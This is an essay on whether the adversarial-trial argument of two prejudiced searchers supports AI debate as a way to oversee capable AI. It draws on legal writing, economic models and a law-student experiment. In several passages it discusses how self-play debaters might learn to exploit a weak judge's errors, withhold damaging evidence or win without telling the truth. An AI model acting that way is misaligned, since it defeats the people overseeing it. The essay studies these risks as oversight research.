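# Does the "two prejudiced searchers" argument for adversarial truth-finding hold for AI debate?

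## Devlin's argument and the AI debate proposal

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or is less capable than either of them picks a winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. This resembles a trial in England or the United States, where lawyers for two sides argue before a judge or jury who did not investigate the case. People have long asked whether two partisans who want opposite things get closer to the truth in such trials than one official who only wants to know it, and the same question applies to AI debate.

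The English judge Patrick Devlin defended adversarial truth-finding in *The Judge* (1979), writing that "two prejudiced searchers starting from opposite ends of the field" are together "less likely to miss anything than the impartial searcher starting at the middle". The encyclopedia entry *Adversarial system* quotes the sentence and places it on pages 60–61, though its footnote misdates the book to 1970.

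### What Devlin argued

Devlin (1905–1992) became a High Court judge at 42, joined the Court of Appeal in 1960 and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1961, and retired in 1964. His sentence about the two prejudiced searchers opens with "It can also be argued", so he was offering it as one consideration among others in defence of the English trial, not as a universal rule.

Lawyers disagree about what a trial is for. The Australian chief justice James Spigelman (2011), in *Truth and the law*, sorted their views into three. Some hold that a court should not look for the truth, only decide whose claim succeeds on the evidence before it. Others think opposed argument is the best means yet devised of discovering truth, and like to quote Lord Eldon's remark of 1822 that truth is best discovered by "powerful statements on both sides of the ...". Spigelman came to hold a middle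 view, that courts do seek the truth but sometimes put other values first, such as a fair trial. Devlin's sentence supports the second view, but for a different reason than Eldon's remark about what advocates say to a court. It concerns a search, most of which happens before anyone enters the courtroom.

Devlin compares one impartial searcher who starts in the middle with two prejudiced searchers who start at opposite ends, so the number of searchers, their starting points and their prejudice all change at once. Testing whether the prejudice itself helps would require comparing the two prejudiced searchers with two impartial ones who also start at opposite ends. The natural reason to think it helps is that a person who badly wants something to be there keeps looking after a neutral person would have stopped. Economists later turned this idea into formal models of search.

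### Two kinds of trial

The American legal scholar Monroe Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, defined an adversary system by its "impartial and relatively passive arbiter", who hears conflicting views and decides who wins. The parties investigate, choose their witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The barrister Leslie Thomas (2023), in *Does The Adversarial System Serve Us Well?*, took the classic account of the English version from Lord Denning's judgment in a 1957 case, *Jones v National Coal Board*. Denning explained that in a civil dispute the judge may not even call a witness who might throw light on the facts. He cited an earlier judge, Lord Greene, who warned that a judge who takes over the questioning "descends into the arena" and may find his vision "clouded by the dust of conflict". As a result, a fact that neither side brings forward may never reach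 the court. The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein (2011), in *The Adversarial System and the Search for Truth*, wrote that the model assumes the parties' self-interest will bring out everything relevant, and that the judge has to rely on what they present.

In an inquisitorial system, an official directs the investigation. The best-known example is the French investigating judge, an office that goes back to Napoleon's 1808 code of criminal procedure. This judge questions witnesses and suspects, orders searches, and must look for evidence that clears the suspect as well as evidence that incriminates, which is more or less the role of Devlin's impartial searcher. The two systems also treat confessions differently. A guilty plea in an adversarial court leaves nothing to contest, so the case goes on to sentencing, whereas an inquisitorial court treats a confession as one more piece of evidence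 and the prosecution must still present a full case.

No country offers a clean comparison between Devlin's two partisans and his neutral, because real legal systems mix the two approaches. In France, investigating judges took on only 33,000 new cases in 2005, a year with 1.1 million criminal rulings. Police working under prosecutors handled nearly all the rest. When an investigating judge sends a serious case to trial, prosecution and defence argue it much as they would in England, before judges who took no part in the investigation. England also has a neutral inquiry, the coroner's inquest into unexplained deaths, where the coroner gathers the evidence and there are officially no parties. Thomas observed that lawyers for the people involved nevertheless often fight as hard as at any trial.

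### How an AI debate runs

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. Such tasks are a problem for a common training method, which is to show people what a system does and ask them whether it is good. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving wrote that this method could fail for an agent working in computer security or one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person watching either agent might have no idea whether it was behaving well. Amodei and Irving proposed having an AI system point out the flaws in a proposed action and letting the person judge the resulting argument. They also reported small initial experiments, and a longer paper they wrote with Paul Christiano added a theorem.

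"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, for the best place to go on holiday. Suppose both have researched destinations, prices and paperwork. The traveller, who is also the judge, knows her own schedule and tastes but has done no research. Alice proposes Alaska, and the traveller cannot tell whether it is the best choice. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer and sounds convincing. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the traveller had not considered. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

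Amodei and Irving ended the exchange there. They said a debate should stop when it reaches a statement that the human can judge correctly, meaning that the other debater no longer expects to change the human's mind. To finish the story, suppose Alice points out that the flight leaves in ten days. The traveller can check that against her diary. Bob has no reply that would help him, and she picks Alaska.

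The traveller only had to compare ten days with two weeks, not Alaska with Bali. The method depends on reducing a large question to a small one that the judge can settle. But the verdict shows only that Bali fails. Alaska is the best choice only if Bob proposed the strongest rival, and if Portugal was better but neither debater raised it, the traveller will not learn of it. Here the proposal relies on an idea very like Devlin's, that Bob can be trusted to have searched hard because he wants to win.

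Training makes Bob like that. In self-play, copies of one model compete against each other, as copies of AlphaGo Zero did at the board game Go. The copy that the judge picks as the winner gets the reward, whether or not it was right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when both debaters are skilled.

OpenAI also built a game for human players that shows why this might be so. Two debaters see a photograph that is hidden from the judge. Alice honestly says it shows a cat, and Bob must claim it shows a dog. They may say anything, but each may also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. Alice describes one spot as the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit to an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green above or below it. Each lie forces Bob to invent another, until they disagree about a pixel he has no plausible story for, and Alice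 reveals it. When people at OpenAI played the game informally, the honest side tended to win.

The debaters in this game have an information gap over the judge, who would need no help if she could see the photograph. OpenAI used images as a stand-in for a harder situation, a capability gap, in which the debaters can work out things that the judge could not from the same material. For example, a judge might read every line of a computer program and still miss a flaw that both debaters see. Jurors mostly face an information gap, since they have not read the lawyers' files. The people who supervise very capable AI systems will face both gaps.

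Experimenters usually test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. In many experiments, the researchers assign the adviser its answer, which is wrong half the time. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who believed every such adviser would do no better than chance. Consultancy therefore measures how well a judge copes with a one-sided case.

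That is useful to know, but Devlin compared two partisans with an impartial searcher, and an adviser with an assigned answer is a prejudiced searcher working alone. The nearest AI counterpart to his impartial searcher would be one model that investigates both answers and reports whatever it finds. It should have as much computing time as the two debaters combined, because debate takes more computation than a direct answer, as OpenAI acknowledged. Even if debate beats consultancy, Devlin may still be wrong about the impartial searcher.

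### Finding and deciding

In this sentence, Devlin claims only that opposed partisans find more of the relevant evidence than a neutral searcher would. This is easy to confuse with the separate claim that a judge who hears the partisans gets the answer right more often, but Devlin's sentence does not mention a judge.

Either claim can hold without the other. Finkelstein described receiving conflicting reports from the parties' experts and being perhaps "ill-equipped", without an expert of his own, to say which was more plausible. In a case like that, the parties may have found everything there was to find, yet the judge still cannot tell which side is right. This example is awkward for AI debate, because Amodei and Irving used the same scene to explain why their method might work, likening it to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". In the photograph game, both players see the whole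 picture from the start, so they have nothing to search for, and anything the judge gains comes from their arguments and their choice of what to show her. A good result in that game is evidence that debate helps a judge decide, but almost no evidence on whether opposed debaters would find more than a neutral searcher.

Devlin's picture also leaves out the step of showing the judge what the search found. A searcher who finds something that helps the other side has good reason to withhold it. This often does no harm, because the opponent will find it too. But if only one searcher could have found it, withholding it keeps it from the judge, even though the pair, as Devlin promised, has missed nothing.

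AI debate needs both claims to be true. The verdict trains the debaters, and people would act on it, so a full record is of little use if the judge misreads it. And even a shrewd judge can do nothing about a flaw that neither debater raised.

### Four questions

Whether Devlin's argument holds for AI debate depends on four questions. The closest to his wording is whether opposition brings out evidence that the judge would otherwise miss. A fair test must include a neutral searcher with equal resources and measure which evidence reached the judge as well as who won.

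Thomas thought the adversarial system was fairest when the lawyers were evenly matched, and Keith Findley (2011) put "imbalance between the parties" near the top of his case against American criminal procedure in *Adversarial Inquisitions*. Devlin saw a mismatch himself in 1957, when he presided over the murder trial of John Bodkin Adams, an Eastbourne doctor. He thought that the defence had prepared meticulously, while the prosecution, led by an Attorney-General busy with his duties as a minister, had not prepared adequately. The jury acquitted Adams. Using two copies of one AI model seems to avoid this problem because they have the same skill, but equal skill may not be enough if one side of a question is easier to argue.

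Amodei and Irving acknowledged that the judge might not be able to evaluate the debaters' claims. People might not be clever enough to settle even the simplest fact left in dispute, or they might believe whatever they want.

Finally, any advantage has to survive training, and the courts offer less guidance on this. Eldon's barrister was an officer of the court to whom the result was "a matter of indifference". When Spigelman became chief justice in 1998, he praised adversarial argument as a mechanism for identifying truth. After years of judging, he concluded that it works when the disputants have the indifference Eldon described, and that people seeking victory do not necessarily arrive at the truth. Self-play rewards only victory, and it does so over a great many debates, so debaters can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently. Amodei and Irving offered no guarantee that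 debaters trained this way would make true statements.

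## The case for partisan search

The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay made Devlin's argument long before him, in the 1828 essay *History*. Macaulay complained that the historians of his day wrote like advocates. He thought David Hume, for example, emphasized every circumstance that supported his case and passed quickly over the rest. But he thought this did less harm than one would expect, because the fallacies of rival historians correct each other, as those of rival lawyers do. He agreed with the common opinion that a court decides most fairly after hearing two able men argue "as unfairly as possible" on opposite sides.

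Macaulay conceded that the more eloquent side sometimes wins with the worse case, but he was certain that "no important consideration will altogether escape notice". This is a stronger claim than Devlin's "less likely to miss anything", and Macaulay offered no argument for it. It is more plausible for historians than for lawyers. If Hume left out an awkward letter, a rival could go to the same archive and print it, but a barrister cannot freely search the other side's files. Even for history, Macaulay wanted more than two partisans, and he regretted that nobody still wrote the "high, grave, impartial summing up" he admired in Thucydides.

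### Why an impartial searcher might stop too soon

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the argument a psychological basis. In *The Adversary System*, a chapter of *Talks on American Law*, he considered an official investigating a dispute alone. At some early point the evidence begins to look like a familiar kind of case. The official labels it as that kind, and from then on notices what fits the label and overlooks what does not. Fuller attributed this to the investigator's need for a tentative theory, rather than to laziness or bias. Without a theory, the investigator cannot tell which testimony is relevant, but the tentative theory gradually becomes fixed.

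Suppose a warehouse burns down a month after its owner doubled the insurance. An investigator who has seen several such fires will think of arson and ask about the owner's debts before asking about the wiring. The owner's lawyer will start with the wiring. On Fuller's account, the lawyer only needs a client who loses if the arson theory goes unchallenged, and need not be cleverer or fairer than the investigator. The judge can then leave the question open until both sides have finished.

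Gerald Walpin, drawing on over 45 years of litigation, argued in *America's Adversarial and Jury Systems* that an advocate has a duty to search out all the evidence that favours the client, while even a hard-working and unbiased investigating judge must ration time across a growing list of cases on a limited budget. He warned that the efficiency admirers see in the inquisitorial system may be a "rush to judgment". Walpin also distrusted the German practice of having the court choose a single expert in each field, because a judge who picks someone with the majority view may never hear that the majority is wrong.

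Walpin's point about budgets is a reason to spend more on searching, which a state could do by hiring more judges. It gives no reason to prefer partisans, and Walpin conceded that the parties too can follow only the leads they can afford. A larger budget is less likely to fix the problem Fuller describes, because an investigator who thinks the case is solved will not use it. A second neutral investigator might help, but not if both learned to investigate from the same warehouse fires.

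### One decisive fact and two searchers

Devlin's image of two prejudiced searchers doesn't separate the effect of prejudice from the effect of having a second searcher. Suppose a dispute depends on one decisive fact, such as a receipt that shows where someone was on a certain evening, and a searcher finds it with probability 0.7. Two neutral searchers who work independently and pool their finds will both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the receipt reaches the judge with probability 0.91. This large improvement comes entirely from having a second searcher, since neither searcher is prejudiced.

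Suppose instead that the two searchers are partisans, and each reports only what helps his own side. The receipt helps one of them and hurts the other, who will withhold it if he finds it. The judge therefore sees the receipt only if the partisan it helps finds it, which happens with probability 0.7, the same as with one neutral searcher. Two neutral searchers would raise that probability by 0.21, the chance that only the partisan hurt by the receipt finds it.

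So two partisans do better than neutral searchers only if partisanship makes them search harder. To do better than one neutral searcher, the partisan whom the fact helps must find it with a probability above 0.7. To do better than two neutral searchers who pool their finds, he must find it with a probability above 0.91. That means cutting his miss rate from 30% to below 9%, which is a lot to expect from partisanship. And if the fact helps a weak side that finds it with probability 0.4, the judge does worse than she would with one neutral searcher of ordinary ability.

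The figure of 0.91 assumes that the two neutral searchers overlook things independently. Fuller's argument suggests that they will not, since two people with the same training may settle on the same wrong theory. If each searcher misses the fact with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ (0 if independent, 1 if they always miss together), then both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1−p). For p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.09 + 0.168 = 0.258, so the fact reaches the judge with probability 0.742. A second neutral searcher therefore adds about four percentage points, compared with 21 if the misses were independent.

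To outperform two neutral searchers who think alike, the partisan whom the fact helps needs to find it with a probability of only a little over 0.742, and moderate zeal might be enough. Partisan search therefore has its best chance where neutral colleagues would all overlook the same thing.

As a simpler remedy, a court could ask one neutral investigator to look for all the evidence of arson and another to look for all the evidence of an accident, and require both to report whatever they find. This would keep the different starting points without giving either investigator a reason to hide evidence. The case for prejudice itself therefore depends on whether wanting to win makes people look harder.

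### Why advocates might search harder

In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a reason to expect this, based on how investigators are paid. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates their model using government budgets as an example. A decision maker can raise a ministry's budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to raise it and, independently, a good reason to cut it. If both reasons exist, or neither does, the budget should stay as it is. Looking for either reason takes effort that nobody else can observe, and a search may turn up hard evidence or nothing. Investigators cannot forge or hide evidence. The decision maker can see what they bring her, but she cannot write a contract that pays for good evidence, because no outsider could verify whether she had received it. She can only base their pay on the decision she makes.

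A single investigator is hard to motivate under these rules. If he finds a reason to raise the budget and also a reason to cut it, the two cancel out and the budget stays the same, as it would if he had done no work. The decision maker can offer a bonus for any change in the budget, but an investigator who has found a reason to raise it will then lose the bonus if he also finds a reason to cut it.

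Suppose each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability 0.4. If a lone investigator must decide at the outset whether to search one side or both, he will search both only if the bonus is at least 12.5. He earns the bonus if the budget changes, which happens with probability 0.48, so at that bonus his expected pay is 6 for 2 units of effort. Now suppose two advocates replace him, one who earns a bonus if the budget rises and one who earns it if the budget falls. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each of them search. Each wins it with probability 0.24, so their expected pay totals 2, which just covers their effort. If a search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus will get the lone investigator to search both sides.

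The problem is worse if the lone investigator can see his results as they come in, because he then stops at the first find, however large the bonus. A second find could only cancel the first. Fuller described the same early stopping, but here it results from how the investigator is paid, without any psychological bias. If he could hide evidence, he would also hide one of two conflicting finds. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, also considers contracts that reward the information itself and concludes that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

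Dewatripont and Tirole's result is often useful, but its lone investigator is not much like Devlin's impartial searcher. He doesn't care about the truth, and he stops looking because his bonus depends on the decision. Someone who wanted the right answer for its own sake would keep looking, and so would someone whose employer could check the work. The model therefore supports using advocates when the only available reward depends on who wins, but it gives no reason to think they are better at finding things than an equally motivated neutral searcher.

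Even advocates stop searching early in some conditions. Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two rounds. If the spending ministry finds its evidence in the first round, the finance ministry can hope for a draw at best, and if a draw pays nothing, it has no reason to keep searching. To keep both sides working, the decision maker must pay half as much for a draw as for a win, but then an advocate can sometimes collect money without doing anything. Having the finance ministry start only after the spending ministry has reported reduces this waste, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less evidence.

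Advocates also need money to search. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. They added that inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas each side in an adversarial case can search only as much as it can afford. A side with little money is like the weak side in the receipt example, which finds the fact with probability 0.4.

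The motive that makes someone search hard can also make him hide what he finds. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, both to persuade her and because she will suspect him of hiding something if he arrives with nothing. But he also reveals less of what he finds. In the receipt example, disagreement makes the adviser more likely to find the receipt but less likely to hand it over if it tells against him. With only one adviser, the decision maker has to trade off more searching against less disclosure. A second adviser with the opposite opinion would want to hand over what the first one hides, provided that he can find it.

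### What the judge can make of it

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied disclosure without search. The parties in their model already have the information and can conceal it but not falsify it. They found that a shrewd and well-informed decision maker may be able to learn everything without the competition between parties that is conventionally thought to bring it out. Suppose a house buyer knows that the seller has a full surveyor's report. If she assumes the worst about any page he leaves out, he will want to show her every page that is better than her worst assumption, and she will end up knowing the whole report from one interested party.

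Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough to bring out the truth when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. It helps most when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because the decision maker then needs to know less and be less shrewd. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it turns out to be. A dispute between two answers seems to meet this condition, since the truth always favours one side.

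But it meets the condition only if the side the truth favours has the evidence. In the receipt example, that side lacks it 30% of the time, and suspicion is then much less useful to the judge. The house buyer knows the report exists, but a judge who sees no receipt cannot tell whether a partisan hid it, nobody found it, or there never was one.

A judge can learn something from a searcher's silence if she knows how good the searchers are. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two parties with one who investigates alone, assuming that the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure was still strictly better, because under it the arbitrator can choose which party bears the burden of proof.

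Numbers from the receipt example show how that can work. Suppose the two answers are equally likely, and one decisive fact supports whichever is true. Anne's lawyer finds that fact with probability 0.7 when Anne is right, and Brian's lawyer finds it with probability 0.4 when Brian is right. The judge always recognises the fact when a lawyer presents it. If neither lawyer produces anything, Brian is probably right, since Anne's lawyer would most likely have found something if she were. A judge who puts the burden of proof on Anne, and so rules for Brian when neither lawyer produces anything, gets 85% of cases right. A lone investigator who finds the fact with the average probability of 0.55 whoever is right, and otherwise guesses, gets 77.5%. But the judge must know which lawyer is better, because if she puts the burden on Brian by mistake, she gets only 70% right.

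A judge who hears only what partisans choose to tell her also gets an unrepresentative sample. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) modelled an adversarial court as one that compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court as one that averages all the evidence. Neither was always better. If five honest valuers price a house at 200, 205, 210, 215 and 300 thousand pounds, the average is 226 thousand. A judge who sees only the lowest and highest valuations and splits the difference arrives at 250 thousand, because the outlier is half of what she has seen. But partisans have the advantage of knowing more about their own case than the neutral court does.

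In all these models, the judge understands what reaches her. Suppose instead that she recognises a decisive fact with probability v when she sees it, and guesses between two answers if she doesn't see it or doesn't recognise it. Her chance of being right is then ½ + ½ × v × the probability that the fact reaches her. The table applies this formula to the receipt for v = 0.9 and v = 0.2.

| Who searches | Fact reaches the judge | Judge right if v = 0.9 | Judge right if v = 0.2 |
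|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral searcher | 0.70 | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| Two neutral searchers, independent misses | 0.91 | 91.0% | 59.1% |
| Two neutral searchers, misses correlated at 0.8 | 0.742 | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| Two partisans who search no harder | 0.70 | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| Two partisans, fact helps a weak side | 0.40 | 68.0% | 54.0% |

Raising disclosure from 0.70 to 0.91 increases the perceptive judge's accuracy by more than nine percentage points and the other judge's by about two. Even if the fact always reached the other judge, she would be right in only 60% of cases. If she could recognise it, her accuracy would rise from 57% to 81.5% without any improvement in the search.

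Two partisans therefore serve a judge better than neutral searchers with the same resources only under certain conditions:

- The partisan whom a fact helps must be more likely to find it than the neutral searchers would be. Wanting to win has to produce extra searching, and enough of it to make up for whatever the opponent withholds.
- Neither side can be much weaker than the other, unless the judge knows which one is weaker and allows for it.
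- A fact that only the opponent can find must reach the judge in some other way, for example through a duty to disclose it.
- Neutral searchers must tend to overlook the same things. If their misses are independent, a second neutral searcher is very hard to beat.
- The judge must be able to recognise a decisive fact when she sees it. If she seldom can, it hardly matters who does the searching.

### Law students buying facts

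*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment on whether partisans search harder. It tested the belief that opposed lawyers maximise the chance that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out". In the experiment, 104 first-year law students played attorneys in a criminal case. Two friends who gambled together had quarrelled in a tavern. One knocked the other down and threw something at him, and the man on the floor stabbed his attacker in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was justified self-defence.

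The students investigated by buying facts from the experimenter. They had five opportunities to buy as many as they liked, and paid in points that they believed would affect how much money they took home. Each additional fact cost more than the one before, since in a real investigation the remote facts are the hardest to find. Afterwards they chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Lind and colleagues told half of the students to advance one party's interests and made their pay depend partly on the verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and did not tie their pay to the verdict. Each student also learned whether the opposing attorney was partisan or neutral. The researchers controlled the evidence so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side. Because some neutral students faced a neutral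 opponent, the researchers could compare two partisans with two neutral searchers.

Partisans bought more facts than neutral students only when most of the facts were against them. When only a quarter of the facts favoured them, partisans bought an average of 26 and neutral students about 20, a statistically significant difference. When the evidence was balanced, partisans bought an average of 21 and neutral students between 22 and 23, a difference well within chance. When three-quarters of the facts favoured them, partisans bought about 18 and neutral students 23, although that gap could also have been chance. The natural explanation, which Lind and colleagues gave, is that neutral students stop when they feel sure of what happened, whereas partisans stop when they have enough to win, which takes longer with a bad case.

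The extra work thus came from the losing side, which is more often the wrong side if early evidence usually points the right way. In the lopsided cases, the total number of facts bought hardly changed. From the reported averages, two opposed partisans together bought between 44 and 45 facts, and two neutral students together bought between 42 and 43.

Partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral students passed on the same mixture of facts they had found. The judge received 18 or 19 different facts from two partisans and about 20 from two neutral students, with no reliable difference between them. The experiment found no support for the plainest reading of Devlin's claim, that two partisans together turn up more.

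Partisan search did change the balance of facts that the judge heard. When the facts split 25 to 75, two neutral students gave the judge a 25 to 75 split, and two partisans gave about 36 to 64. Lind and colleagues credited the extra digging by the student with the weak case. Judging by their averages, the other student's complacency seems to have mattered about as much. The student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, and a quarter of those is about seven favourable facts. The student with the strong case bought 17, and three-quarters of those is about thirteen. Seven to thirteen is close to the split that the judge saw. If the partisan with the strong case had bought as many facts as a neutral student did, the split would have been nearer 28 to 72.

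Lind and colleagues saw a benefit in this, because early evidence can be unrepresentative by chance, and a procedure that favours the underdog partly corrects for that. But they acknowledged in a footnote that if the early evidence was accurate, the judge no longer sees how strong the better case is. The partisans could not tell these situations apart, and the pull towards the middle was the same in both. When one side was partisan and the other neutral, the result was a bias towards the partisan. A balanced case reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, and a case that was 75 to 25 in the partisan's favour reached her as 88 to 12.

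The experiment tested only part of Devlin's argument. It measured how hard people look and what they hand over, but not how often two partisans find the evidence that settles a case. The experimenters fixed the proportion of favourable facts, so a determined student could buy more facts but could not uncover a decisive one. No judge returned a verdict that could be right or wrong, either.

### How far the experiments reach

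Thibaut and Walker included this study in their book *Procedural Justice* (1975), which argued that the adversarial system is superior. The psychologist Shari Seidman Diamond and the legal scholar and sociologist Hans Zeisel reviewed the book in 1977. They thought the fact-buying study was one of the two best in it, but questioned whether the results applied to real lawyers. Each student had a single case, whereas a civil lawyer or an overworked public defender has dozens. A lawyer with a bad case might dig deeper, or might settle it and spend the time on a case with better prospects. Diamond and Zeisel attributed this problem to the study's design rather than to the use of a laboratory, since an experimenter could easily give each student many cases.

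Their doubt fits a later model by Beniers and colleagues, in which an advocate gives up once the best available result is a draw that brings no reward. A partisan who is losing can work harder or stop working, depending on whether winning still looks possible and what else they could be doing.

In the experiment, partisans who faced another partisan disclosed slightly more of the damaging facts than partisans who faced a neutral searcher. Lind and colleagues guessed that students eager to win had mistaken some of the damaging facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel instead pointed out that defence lawyers often ask their own client about a criminal record, because the prosecutor will bring it up anyway and it does less harm if the jury hears it from the defence first. If they were right, a competent opponent makes a partisan more candid. Even so, partisans in the experiment still withheld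 most of the facts that hurt their case.

The other study they admired bears on Fuller's argument. Thibaut and Walker first gave half of their subjects a run of earlier cases in which similar conduct had mostly been unlawful, so that they would expect guilt. Every subject then received the same fifty statements, half pointing each way, from either one presenter or two opposed presenters. The expectation of guilt influenced the verdict more when there was only one presenter. Thibaut and Walker took this as support for Fuller, and it does support his argument as it applies to judges. But Fuller was worried about an investigator who stops looking, and these subjects were given all their evidence. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people simply discount what partisans tell them and trust a presenter who seems balanced.

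Their main objection was to the comparison between legal systems. Student subjects may not represent other adults well, and some of the book's inquisitorial procedures were "only parodies of the real world", such as a judge who learns everything by questioning the parties and decides alone when to stop. They noted that real European courts also rely on opposing lawyers, who suggest most of the evidence. Laboratory results favoring the adversarial procedure could therefore hardly settle whether English or French courts are better, and they thought the best arrangement might lie somewhere between the two. This objection is weaker against the fact-buying study, which compared two partisan lawyers with two neutral lawyers who had the same opportunities to search.

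## The case against it from the courts

In *Courts on Trial* (1949), the American appeals judge Jerome Frank quoted Macaulay's argument and agreed with part of it. He wrote that partisan lawyers sometimes bring in evidence that a dispassionate inquiry would have overlooked. But he thought they also often keep vital evidence out or present it in a distorted way.

Frank called the thinking behind adversarial trials the "fight" theory, because he traced such trials back to the private brawls they replaced. He contrasted it with a "truth" theory, under which a court should try to get as close as it can to what actually happened. Many lawyers believe the two theories coincide, because they think a hard fight brings out the facts. Frank disagreed, comparing a court in the middle of such a fight to a surgeon with pepper in his eyes. *The value of truth* (Bankowski, 1981) describes Frank's chapter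 as a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods, and notes that his book also proposes many reforms.

### What a trial judge saw

Frankel (1975) took up Frank's argument in *The Search for Truth*, after nine years as a federal trial judge in New York. In most flat disagreements about facts, one side is wrong, as when the parties dispute whether a driver passed a red light. A large share of the lawyers in court on any given day would therefore lose if the truth came out. Frankel thought that an advocate serves the truth only by coincidence, and not "much more than half the time". He concluded that the adversary system "rates truth too low".

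Frankel described lawyers' methods from experience. Lawyers meet to decide whether to ask a witness a certain question, and how to word it so that the answer comes as a trickle and not a "destructive geyser". They shop for an agreeable expert, and they make honest witnesses look unreliable. A lawyer who suspects that a client's tape recordings contain something awkward may prefer not to listen to them. Frankel granted that these skills also expose liars, but he thought them "equally lethal for heroes and villains".

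The tape recordings are a problem for Devlin in particular because he pictured two searchers who can both search the whole field. The tapes are in one lawyer's office, where the opponent cannot look and the lawyer would rather not look. The economic models of partisan search assume that an advocate finds what he can and then decides what to reveal, but Frankel's lawyer has a reason to avoid finding evidence in the first place.

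A more active judge may not be the remedy. Frankel started out as an active judge but gradually gave it up, because an American trial judge sees the case from "a peak of Olympian ignorance". Nobody has investigated it for him. If he asks questions, he may expose one side's secrets without ever learning that the other side had any, or he may pursue an idea that both lawyers have already explored and dropped.

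Frankel preferred to change what lawyers owe the court, and he drafted a rule that would require a lawyer to tell the judge and the opponent about relevant evidence he did not intend to use, unless a legal privilege protected it. The lawyer would also have to correct false or misleading statements by his own client and witnesses, and question witnesses to bring out the whole truth. The rule would treat him as knowing whatever he could have learned through reasonable diligence, so he could not excuse himself by leaving the tapes unplayed. Frankel admitted that wholesale disclosure might be "visionary or outrageous, or both". He also worried that lawyers would put less energy into a case if they had to judge its honesty while working on it. Che and Kartik's model gives that worry some support, since the adviser in it searches hard partly because he wants to persuade.

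### Freedman's reply

Freedman opposed Frankel's reforms. Frankel reported that Freedman had argued in 1966 that a defence lawyer must try to discredit even a witness he knows to be telling the truth. Freedman thought that a trial protects individual dignity and rights as well as finding facts, and that critics such as Frankel had not shown how their reforms could respect the American constitution. He cited a Bulgarian treason trial in which the defence lawyer announced that he had to help the prosecution find the objective truth, then ridiculed his own client's defence. The state executed the client and later found that the verdict had been wrong. Frankel's rule is much less extreme, but the example shows that a lawyer who owes his first duty to the truth may simply accept the official version of it.

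Freedman also argued that opposition makes the authorities more careful before a trial begins. He cited the law professor John Mitchell's account of a community where defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug prosecutions relied on one police officer's uncorroborated word. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug purchases with concealed transmitters and marked money. The evidence in later cases improved, even though the defence did not need to find any new facts in those four trials. An experiment that counts the facts in one case at a time, like the 1973 study of law students, cannot detect this kind of effect.

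He then criticized the impartial searcher, writing that European judges rely heavily on a file that the police have compiled. The legal scholar Boštjan Zupančič, who had clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, said that someone who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request "cannot but be partial". Benjamin Kaplan, later a judge in Massachusetts, found in a 1960 study of German civil courts that the judges' search for facts was "neither broad nor vigorous".

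Thomas added evidence from Jacqueline Hodgson's research on France, which he acknowledged was two decades old. French prosecutors, who supervise most investigations there, had tens of cases each, stayed in their offices and reviewed the files afterwards. In one area they told the police to stop bringing suspects to court bloodstained because it looked bad, but did not ask how the suspects got that way. All this is good evidence that real officials fall well short of Devlin's impartial searcher, but weaker evidence against impartial search itself, since these officials had little time and took most of their facts from the police.

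Frankel had also remarked that people who look for facts in history, geography or medicine do not copy the adversarial trial. Freedman answered that they often do, and suffer for it when they don't. The military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that 75% of infantrymen do not fire their weapons in combat. More than four decades later, three historians concluded that he had apparently invented the data. A patient whose first opinion comes from a doctor who favours radical surgery would do well to get a second from one who is sceptical of it.

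Both examples are good arguments for criticism, but neither critic resembles an advocate. Although the two doctors start from opposite ends of the field, as Devlin wanted, they examine the same patient and have no client who would give them a motive to hide a scan.

### Truth about what?

Freedman doubted that a verdict can be true in the way a scientific result can. The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška had already examined that difficulty in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, where he wrote that anyone who asks which procedure better leads to the truth must first answer the question "Truth about what?"

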